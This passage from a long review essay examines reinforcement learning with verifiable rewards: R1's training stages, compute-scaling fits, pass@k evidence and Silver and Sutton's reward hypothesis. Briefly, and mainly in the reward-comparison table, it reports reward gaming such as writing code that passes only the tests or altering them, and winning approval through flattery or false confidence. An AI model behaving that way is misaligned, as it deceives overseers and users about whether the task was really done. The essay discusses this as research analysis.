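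This looks like what the reward-is-enough hypothesis predicts, since a simple reward encouraged several abilities that it didn't specify. But DeepSeek acknowledges in its supplement that the pretraining text contained a lot of worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Before reinforcement learning began, R1-Zero had probably been trained on many passages in which somebody notices a mistake and goes back. Reinforcement learning made this behaviour common because it led to correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also created abilities that the base model lacked.

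R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning, and wasn't good at following instructions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages. It first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and then applied reinforcement learning. Next came a second round of training on examples, about 600,000 on reasoning and 200,000 on other tasks such as writing. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, this time with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as for correct answers. Guo and colleagues measured performance after each stage, in per cent:

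| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | After first reinforcement learning | After second set of examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese maths olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
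| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The model first trained on conversational examples scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference. The finished R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science test. These results give some support to Silver and Sutton's view that imitating people can hold a system back, although Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the small number of examples. The helpfulness scores are evidence against that view, since they hardly changed during the first round of reinforcement learning and rose by about 25 points in the last stage, when the reward included a model of people's preferences.

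### What more computing buys

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). According to Khatri and colleagues, that was 3.75 per cent of the computing used to pretrain its base model. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1.

To find out what such increases achieve, Khatri and colleagues ran experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

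R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of held-out questions that the model answers correctly after an amount of computing C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With B at 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model makes 80 per cent of the total gain by twice C_mid and 94 per cent by four times C_mid.

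In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and used it to forecast the next 50,000. The actual results followed the forecast closely. Such forecasts are useful to developers because a method that looks better in a short run may have a lower maximum performance than its rival.

Most of the adjustments tested changed how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few seemed to change the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Allowing longer answers slowed training at first but led to better results later. A larger model did best, overtaking the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. So the gains from reinforcement learning depend partly on the pretrained model.

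This doesn't show that reinforcement learning must soon stop improving models. The formula has a ceiling built into it, and accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent anyway. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule in which every doubling of computing adds the same amount, with no ceiling. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing, the maths-only run stayed closer to the rule without a ceiling, while a run on maths and code flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted.

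Both formulas were fairly reliable for maths tests and less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had measured progress mainly on questions like those in training, so their forecasts are less useful for predicting how well a model will do on different tasks.

The curves might also flatten because extra computing in Khatri and colleagues' main experiments meant repeated passes through the same 52,000 or so maths problems. Unlike an opponent in self-play, a fixed set of problems gets easier as the model improves, until the model learns nothing from most of them.

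### Generated problems and model judges

One way around this is to generate new problems automatically. He and colleagues gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a hundred topics and asked it to write small programs called environments. Each environment can create any number of problems at a chosen difficulty, put them into words and check the answers.

In one such environment, the program fills a grid with random numbers, and the model must find the path with the smallest sum from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Larger grids are harder. The verifier computes the smallest sum with a standard algorithm and compares it with the model's answer. The language model that wrote this environment doesn't need to be able to solve a large grid without running code, because the code it wrote computes the solution.

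He and colleagues asked for eight environments per topic, then used a language model to reject or revise faulty ones. They also removed any that didn't become harder when the difficulty setting went up. That left 418 environments, from which they generated 16,000 training problems. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on these problems, improved from 65.9 to 75.2 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a broad reasoning test. It also improved from 82.3 to 91.4 per cent on school maths problems and from 9.8 to 14.0 per cent on AIME, although none of the training data came from maths collections.

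Training with code that checked the answers raised the BIG-Bench Hard score by 14 per cent relative to the starting model, while training on answers that the language model had written itself raised it by only 4 per cent. Spreading the same number of problems across more environments also helped, so variety matters as well as quantity. The experiment used one small model and one modest set of puzzles, and the environments came from a system trained on human text, but it shows that people don't have to write each problem and its answer.

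When a task has no exact check, developers can go back to a learned judge. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek used two reward models, trained on rankings of answers, to score helpfulness and harmlessness. When the wording of an answer may vary, developers can also have a language model compare it with a reference answer, as DeepSeek did to select some of R1's training examples. Or they can write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and have a language model mark each point separately. A rubric for medical advice might include mentioning drug interactions.

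These methods make reinforcement learning possible on far more tasks, but a neural network again assigns the reward, and the policy may learn to earn high scores from that network without doing the task well. Models can also cheat an exact verifier.

### One bit per answer

The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that outcome rewards carry very little information for the computing they require. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and less when the result is easy to predict. Each result carries about 0.81 bits on average if a quarter of the answers are correct, and about 0.01 bits if one in a thousand is correct.

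In Khatri and colleagues' main experiments, a model could write about 14,000 tokens for a single pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit. Pretraining corrects the model at every token. OpenAI's base model has a log-perplexity of 0.76 on the company's code, or about 1.1 bits per token, so a 14,000-token sample contains about 15,000 bits. The gap widens as tasks get longer, because an agent that works for a week and then passes or fails still receives at most one bit. That is a serious problem for the era of experience, in which agents are supposed to pursue goals over months or years.

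One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the surprise in a page of code comes from details such as the programmer's choice of names, whereas the verifier's bit indicates whether the code works. Cheng and colleagues' 200 training steps involved about 1.6 million graded answers, so the verifier supplied at most 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph. That was enough to make a model with 14 billion parameters consistently better at maths. But such a small signal could more plausibly steer a model that has already learned a great deal than teach one from nothing, as Ineffable Intelligence wants to do.

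The objection also applies to only one kind of reinforcement learning. AlphaZero learned from nothing because its search gave the network feedback at every position, not only at the end of the game. A good value function could likewise identify which step of a language model's reasoning helped, though DeepSeek found this hard to do. Partial credit is a simpler improvement. In their experiments with Q, Agashe and colleagues gave a reward of 0.4 instead of 0 to a program that passed two out of five tests.

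Developers can also do the inefficient reinforcement learning once and pass on the results through distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers token by token. Verma (2026) notes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that the Qwen team reported reaching a leading maths score this way with about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needed. Verma adopted distillation after reinforcement learning failed to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in full software projects, even once the training was stable. However, distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task, so it doesn't reduce the computing needed to learn something no model can do.

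That cost was easy to ignore while reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget. For R1-Zero it was 3.75 per cent of the cost of pretraining, so a developer starting there could multiply the computing by about 27 before the two costs matched. A single increase like the one from o1 to o3 would bring reinforcement learning to more than a third of the cost of pretraining. Once the costs match, each further doubling adds more than pretraining did, yet brings no more improvement than the previous doubling, even under the rule with no ceiling.

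## Whether verifiable rewards add abilities or bring out existing ones

As developers spend a larger share of their budgets on reinforcement learning, what they get for the money matters more. Training against a verifier might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers have argued about this since early 2025, mostly using a score called pass@k.

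### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

A model that solves a problem once in fifty tries has a pass@1 of 2 per cent, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds, is about 99 per cent. If training raises the success rate per try from 2 to 60 per cent, pass@1 goes up thirtyfold but pass@256 hardly changes, because the base model could already find the answer given enough tries. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@256 is roughly the share of problems a model is able to solve.

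The two scores can move in opposite directions. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 5 per cent and a pass@256 of almost 100 per cent. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent on both. Most users would prefer the second model, though it can solve only half as many problems.

In these studies, a problem counts as unsolvable, or out of a model's reach, if the model didn't solve it within a fixed number of tries. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so no correct answer is strictly impossible. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1 per cent.

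### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on maths, coding and questions about images. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries.

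Within a single training run, too, accuracy on the training questions with one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell. Six learning algorithms gave nearly the same result, so the choice of GRPO doesn't explain it.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model reasoned in new ways. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers each from the trained model and measured the probability the base model assigned to them. The answers were among those the base model was already likely to write. Two problems is a very small sample, but the finding fits the pass@k curves. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions the base model can already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

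By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's answers scored well above its base model at every number of tries. Herbert Roitblat objected to the 2021 hypothesis on the grounds that reward can select behaviours but can't create them. On this evidence, his objection describes RLVR quite well.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One objection is that a model with hundreds of tries will sometimes be right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would give the correct answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64 per cent of the time.

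Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school maths questions and for five of the six AIME 2024 questions they could judge. They also saw the same crossover in coding, where a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked more systematically whether correct answers came from correct reasoning. Their score, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each chain several times. The base model again caught up on ordinary Pass@K, which checks only the answer. On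 CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer should improve the steps. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group of answers, the average advantage of a sound attempt is

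(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. If α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and p is 0.3, sound attempts have an average advantage of +1.00 and flawed ones −0.43, even though the verifier never looks at the reasoning. The argument fails where a bad habit happens to produce good answers, because training then strengthens the habit. In Wen and colleagues' own run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

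The stricter score weakens Yue and colleagues' case on hard, recent maths, though perhaps by less than it seems. Wen and colleagues name their reliance on a model judge as a key limitation, and a judge that marked down the base model's untidy but valid working would produce some of the gap between the two models. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on two easier maths tests, which the base model could solve within a few tries, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

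### Training for longer

Perhaps the models in these comparisons hadn't trained for long enough. ProRL, a 2025 project led by Mingjie Liu at Nvidia, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with extra measures to keep its answers varied, and reported that this expanded what the model could solve. Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, then tested the project's models question by question, with up to 16,384 tries on some puzzles.

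On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96 per cent of questions on the first try, and its starting model solved 12 per cent. With 2,048 tries, both reached 100 per cent. On three other puzzles, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of tries tested, as we would expect if training had added new abilities. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model led by 28 per cent to 4 with one try but trailed by 30 per cent to 40 with 1,024.

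Overall, the second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had failed, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Random variation can't explain the imbalance, because sampling an unchanged model twice should produce about as many gains as losses.

Guessing could explain part of the starting model's advantage when models get many tries. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tries on each maths question, enough that a program guessing at random would almost always get an AIME question right at least once. They also found that RLVR can concentrate a model's final answers on fewer possibilities, so the trained model may make fewer distinct guesses. The starting model's lead on AIME 2024 with 8,192 tries, 93.3 per cent against 83.3 for the first ProRL model, is therefore weak evidence that it reasoned better. Models could also guess the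 right answers to leg-counting questions.

Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside maths, in areas such as logic puzzles, science and coding. That partly supports ProRL's claim, since a model with little practice in a subject has more room to improve. Larger models gained and lost fewer questions. One with 14 billion parameters solved 8 new questions but could no longer solve 23.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that the losses occur on problems where the model sometimes gives the correct answer but gives a particular wrong one more often. RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is correct. If a model solves a problem once in fifty tries, about 85 per cent of eight-answer groups will contain no correct answer, so the model seldom learns from that problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model favour its most common answers more strongly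 in general, which can lead it to settle on a wrong answer to this one.

The title of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) states a general rule that any model that gets better when allowed one try gets worse when allowed many. This is too strong as a claim about benchmark averages, because some models have improved on both.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report the result that is hardest to explain if the reward causes the improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The model scored 49.4 per cent before this training. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewarding only selected wrong answers by 24.1.

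Other Qwen2.5 models also improved when the reward went to wrong answers. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse under such rewards. So the gain depended on something Qwen had acquired before reinforcement learning.

One possible explanation is a habit of reasoning by writing Python code without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 per cent of its answers, and got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, it wrote code in about 90 per cent of answers or more. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, a rise to 90 per cent would have increased overall accuracy by about 8 points, and a rise to 100 per cent by about 11. The habit therefore explains at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

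Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO's limit on how far one batch can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent either way, a token at 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72 but can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push such tokens up and down equally often, but the limit cuts short only the downward pushes, so whatever the model was already likely to write becomes even more likely.

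Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the effect to shortcuts that let the model use memorised answers.

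The review lists a third explanation, that bad rewards damage stronger models less easily, and leaves the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests this more directly. It trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other had trained on 5 billion more tokens. They still learned differently, so the quality of the sampled answers can't be the full explanation.

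The content of the reward still matters. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But a rising score on an old benchmark doesn't show that a model learned anything from its reward, and a lot of early RLVR research relied on Qwen models and old benchmarks.

### Controlling what the model has seen

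Nobody can be sure which of a model's abilities are new without knowing what was in its pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models (100 million parameters) only on artificial word problems. Each problem had a known number of arithmetic steps, and an attempt counted as correct only if every step was right.

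Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 steps. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 steps, given 128 tries, and almost never those with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then applied GRPO to problems from different ranges:

- On problems of 2 to 10 steps, pass@1 rose and pass@128 didn't, whichever range the model practised on. This is Yue and colleagues' result again.
- Practice on 11 to 14 steps raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 steps.
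- Practice on 17 to 20 steps was too hard to bring such gains.

Pass@128 improved by up to 42 per cent. Training with rewards enabled the model to solve problems it had almost never solved before, provided that training began at what Zhang and colleagues call the "edge of competence".

A second experiment varied the setting of the problems, such as zoos or schools. During pretraining, the models saw long problems in one setting but only two-step problems in the other. If the second setting made up 0.1 per cent of the data or less, reinforcement learning couldn't extend the ability to solve long problems to that setting. At 1 per cent, the model learned to solve even 20-step problems there.

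This accounts for much of the earlier disagreement. Contest maths and coding are well covered in pretraining, so the base model already solves most of the test problems with enough tries, and reinforcement learning can only make it more reliable. Puzzles with little coverage leave more room for reinforcement learning to add abilities. The models here are thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and their world is much tidier, so the thresholds of 1 per cent and 14 steps shouldn't be taken literally.

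Other experiments test whether reward can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and problems whose solutions had structures they hadn't seen. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary maths problems into pairs, so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3 to 69.4 per cent. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they can't show whether the model gained a new ability or became more reliable at using one it already had.

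*Select and Improve* (2026) found a firmer limit when it used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems. The training extended the models' skill to longer chains if their earlier example solutions had included some two-part chains. Models that had seen only single-problem examples did not improve at all, although they could do every part separately. The paper acknowledges that earlier work had found the opposite. The reason for the conflict is unclear, so it would be rash to conclude that reward can never teach models to combine skills from scratch.

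### Moving the edge

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on problems near the limit of what they could solve, finding that limit again in each of three rounds. In each round they sampled 256 answers per problem, chose ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten just out of reach, and trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them. Then they ran ordinary GRPO on a suitable range of problems. The table gives pass@256 in per cent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

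| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The curriculum raised the average by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But the effect of ordinary RLVR varied by model, with a rise of 14 points for Qwen3-8B and a fall of 15 for Llama. Qwen3-8B also improved on all three tests when given one try, so ordinary RLVR doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve when it makes the model more reliable.

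Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a model couldn't solve a problem before the curriculum, and report that 226 became solvable. Their totals imply that in 38 other cases, a model could solve the problem before the curriculum but not after. These counts are approximate, since for one Qwen model the paper lists 86 unsolved problems where its own pass@256 scores imply about 53.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Wen and colleagues used the DeepSeek model in the last row to judge other models' reasoning, yet here it solved no AIME 2024 problem on its first try. Perhaps the test cut its answers short. If so, the curriculum may partly have taught the models to finish before the cutoff.

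Even at face value, the result can't be credited to reward alone, because each round began with 20 demonstrations from a stronger model. That is far fewer than ordinary distillation uses. The demonstrations were included because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is wrong.

### Did the reward supply the ability?

For contest maths and common programming tasks, in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities the model already learned from human text, by selecting for them. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this selection also improves the reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sharpening view with tests on arithmetic, in which RLVR changed which answers the model gave but not how it internally represented its own reasoning errors.

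For puzzles and multi-step problems slightly harder than anything in pretraining, the evidence better supports the view that verifiable rewards add abilities. Zhang and colleagues' models learned, without a teacher, to solve problems that their base models almost never solved. This is modest support for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. When the base model can't make any progress on a problem, training with rewards has mostly failed until somebody added examples.

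The distinction between sharpening existing abilities and creating new ones also matters less than the debate suggests. If a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million tries. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed 36 per cent of the time. In one sense the model has learned nothing new, because it could already get each step right some of the time. But a million attempts would have been impractical, so a mathematician with an unsolved problem would call the improvement a new ability. Such gains may partly explain how reasoning models came to solve open problems, although the studies discussed here tested much smaller models and can't confirm it.

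It also weakens Roitblat's objection. Once selection makes a rare success routine, the model can occasionally solve harder problems, and the next round can select from those successes. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play this way, because every game ended in a win, a draw or a loss that it could learn from. Zhang and colleagues propose the same kind of repeated re-testing for language models, and Cai and colleagues' three rounds are an early attempt, though with help.

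Yue and colleagues suspect that RLVR falls short because it lacks interaction, since their models answered a question and stopped, with no environment to explore. The 2021 hypothesis was about agents in rich environments, so RLVR's failures are only weak evidence against it. RLVR's successes also give the hypothesis little support, because all these models began with pretraining.

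## Grounded, verifiable and human-judged rewards compared

A program that checks whether an answer equals 204 and a wearable device that records a user's sleep can both supply a reward without human judgment. The program compares the answer with one written beforehand, while the device records what happened after the agent gave its advice. Most of the evidence from reasoning models comes from rewards based on known answers, but the forecast of an era of experience depends on rewards that measure what follows from an agent's actions.

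### What makes a reward grounded

Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it comes from the environment and measures an action's effects there. They contrast this with human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action, such as a piece of health advice or a proposed experiment, without seeing its consequences. They argue that prejudgement usually caps performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate.

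A person's judgement can be a grounded reward if it comes after the consequences of an agent's action rather than before them. If an assistant invents a recipe for a cake with miso in it, a pastry chef who reads the recipe and marks it down is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says how it tasted is supplying a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton treat the eater as part of the agent's environment, and they say the same of a user who reports tiredness after exercise or the pain of a headache.

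A reward is verifiable if a program can issue it. An experiment in *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) shows that this has little to do with whether the reward is grounded. Ball, whose company promotes a method for training models to meet written requirements, had five people judge 500 model outputs. On broad questions such as "Is this good medical advice?", they agreed 63.2 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 84.7 per cent on narrower questions, such as whether the advice recommended only approved drugs and flagged any that could be dangerous for the patient. It reached 98.9 per cent when they used a program that checked the requirement, because they were all running the same program. The judgements became more consistent, but none of the three methods measured whether a patient got better.

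Some qualities are hard to capture with either kind of reward. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes developers using preferences when there is no right answer, such as when choosing the better of two poems. Even in maths, only some problems suit exact checking. Ball cites an analysis in which 60.3 per cent of maths problems had a single numerical answer that a simple rule could check, compared with 45.4 per cent of complex questions from a range of subjects.

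### Nine hard cases

Silver and Sutton name exam results, a taster's report, profit and physical measurements as possible grounded rewards. The table shows whether these and five other rewards meet their definition, and whether an agent could raise its score without doing the job better.

| Reward | Who fixes the standard | Does it measure consequences? | Can the agent influence the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
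| Maths answer key | Whoever wrote the key | No | Only by guessing or finding the key |
| Proof checker | The rules of the formal language, and whoever stated the theorem | Yes, but only within the formal system | Only through a bug or a badly stated theorem |
| Unit tests (small programs that test code) | Whoever wrote the tests | Yes, but only for the cases tested | Yes, by writing code that works only on the tests, or by changing them |
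| Pupil's exam result, as a reward for a tutor | The examiners | Yes | Yes, by coaching for the exam |
| Taster's report on a cake | The taster | Yes | To some extent, by raising the taster's expectations |
| Thumbs-up on a chat reply | The user | Only if the user has already felt the effect | Yes, by flattery or false confidence |
| Language model grading by rubric | The rubric's author and the grader's developers | No | Yes, by writing what the grader overrates |
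| Company profit | Customers and accounting rules | Yes | Yes, by pushing costs on to others or misstating the accounts |
| Laboratory measurement | People choose the quantity, and nature determines its value | Yes | Only by interfering with the sample or the instrument |

Whether an exam result is a grounded reward depends on who sits the exam. If a language model sits a Spanish exam itself, the examiner checks its answers against a standard, much as one would with an answer key, whereas if a pupil it has taught sits the exam, the mark measures an effect of the model's teaching.

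A thumbs-up is harder to classify, because the developer receives the same number whether the user has experienced the result or is only predicting it. Silver and Sutton list "likes" among their grounded signals, which seems right for a joke, because the user has already been amused or not. But a user who approves of tax advice before filing a return is prejudging it, just as an expert would.

The laboratory case also gets harder if a simulator replaces the laboratory. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding an agent for the strength of a material in a materials simulator, but a simulator can return only the consequences that its programmers' equations predict, so its reward is only as well grounded as those equations. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls any simulation "microscopic" beside the real world.

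RLVR covers quite different kinds of reward. A proof checker is a small environment in which each step changes what remains to be proved. Running code also has consequences that the agent can observe, and Silver and Sutton treat this as part of the move towards experience. Checking an answer against a key has no comparable consequences.

An answer key still limits a model much less than an expert's ratings do. An expert may mark down a strange method, but a key covers only the final answer, so a model can learn a method that nobody taught it. However, a correct answer will be penalised if whoever wrote the key made a mistake, and a key can include only questions that someone has already answered. A proof checker has neither limitation, so formal mathematics suits Silver and Sutton's argument unusually well.

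Rewards that ignore consequences don't always limit a model to human-level performance. Ball describes how DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained with a language model judging its proofs. The judge followed an explicit rubric and had to list the faults it found, and a further check tested whether those faults were real. The system solved five of six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a university contest in which the best human score was 90. Judging a proof without observing its consequences does little harm because its validity depends only on what is written, whereas the merit of a cake recipe or a course of treatment depends on its results.

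An agent can learn more than its designers know from a reward grounded in the real world, but such a reward also depends on more things that the agent can influence, which can make it easier to game. A model that can't access the answer key can only guess at its contents, whereas an agent rewarded for profit could find unwelcome ways to make money anywhere in the economy.

### Does RLVR revive the 2021 hypothesis?

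In "Reward is Enough", Silver and colleagues acknowledged that a suitably chosen reward can, in principle, produce any behaviour, but said their hypothesis was meant to be "much stronger". They proposed that intelligence would arise as a by-product of pursuing almost any practical goal in a complex world. Their most extreme example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent machinery and eventually set up a company.

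A model that gets better at maths because training rewards correct maths answers is an example of the weaker claim. The case for a revival rests on skills that training did not directly reward, such as R1-Zero checking its own work and models improving at school maths after He and colleagues trained them on puzzles. These are modest versions of what the pebble collector is supposed to do, and they involve language, for which the 2021 paper had no comparable demonstrations.

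R1-Zero's behaviour is also weak evidence that reward is enough. TechTalks objected in 2021 that "Reward Is Enough" offered no specific evidence and only repeatedly asserted that known solutions were consistent with its claim. R1-Zero's behaviour is consistent with the claim too, but it is equally consistent with reward having made habits from human text more frequent, which the pass@k studies suggest happened in contest maths.

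Pretraining on human text isn't disqualifying by itself, because Silver and colleagues allow for innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn, and designers can build such knowledge into artificial agents. Pretraining could be seen as a very large amount of innate knowledge. But they expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer, and they deny that supervised learning from human data could be enough for general intelligence. R1-Zero's pretraining used far more computing than its reinforcement learning, so the supposedly innate part was much larger.

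Developers of language models also reverse the order of learning by starting with pure imitation and adding rewards afterwards. In the 2021 paper, imitation is one of the abilities that reward produces, as when a baby watches its mother because doing so is useful. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, makes the same contrast with evolution, which produced agents that seek rewards and can choose to imitate.

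RLVR also lacks the setting that the hypothesis describes. Silver and colleagues expected general intelligence to come from a single reward in a single complex environment, experienced as one continuing stream. They wrote that an animal's problems are not "parcelled neatly into disjoint, sequential tasks". RLVR divides training into separate questions of this kind, and a model's answer to one question has no effect on the situation it faces in the next. Silver and colleagues' formal definition of reinforcement learning does cover RLVR, because it allows short episodes, but it also covers RLHF, because it allows rewards from surveys and thumbs-up buttons.

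Most important, people choose the tasks. Patel calls the environments used in RLVR "human furnished playgrounds" for teaching particular skills. "Reward Is Enough" claimed that intelligence should emerge under many different rewards and environments, and a carefully selected set of contest problems can't test that. R1-Zero became good at maths but was a poor general assistant. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because maths problems don't demand helpfulness, but it implies that a model's abilities depend heavily on which tasks its developers thought to include.

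RLVR has therefore revived the method that "Reward Is Enough" recommended, trial and error with a simple reward, but has done little to test the paper's central claim. A better test would give an agent one simple goal, such as collecting pebbles, in an open-ended environment and measure whether its reasoning, planning and language improved without being directly rewarded.

Silver and Sutton took a more generous view of DeepSeek's work in 2025, presenting R1 as a success for self-generated data over expert data and citing it alongside AlphaProof as a sign that the new era was imminent. Yet the same essay assigns training a model to match answers that experts consider correct to the era of human data, and R1-Zero largely learned maths that way. The two descriptions can be reconciled because the model wrote its own attempts but was judged by a standard that people supplied.

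### Sutton's objections to language models

Five months after the essay appeared, Sutton was much less generous toward language models. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked him why they couldn't serve as the foundation for learning from experience. Sutton answered that they learn what a person did in a given situation, so they can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen.

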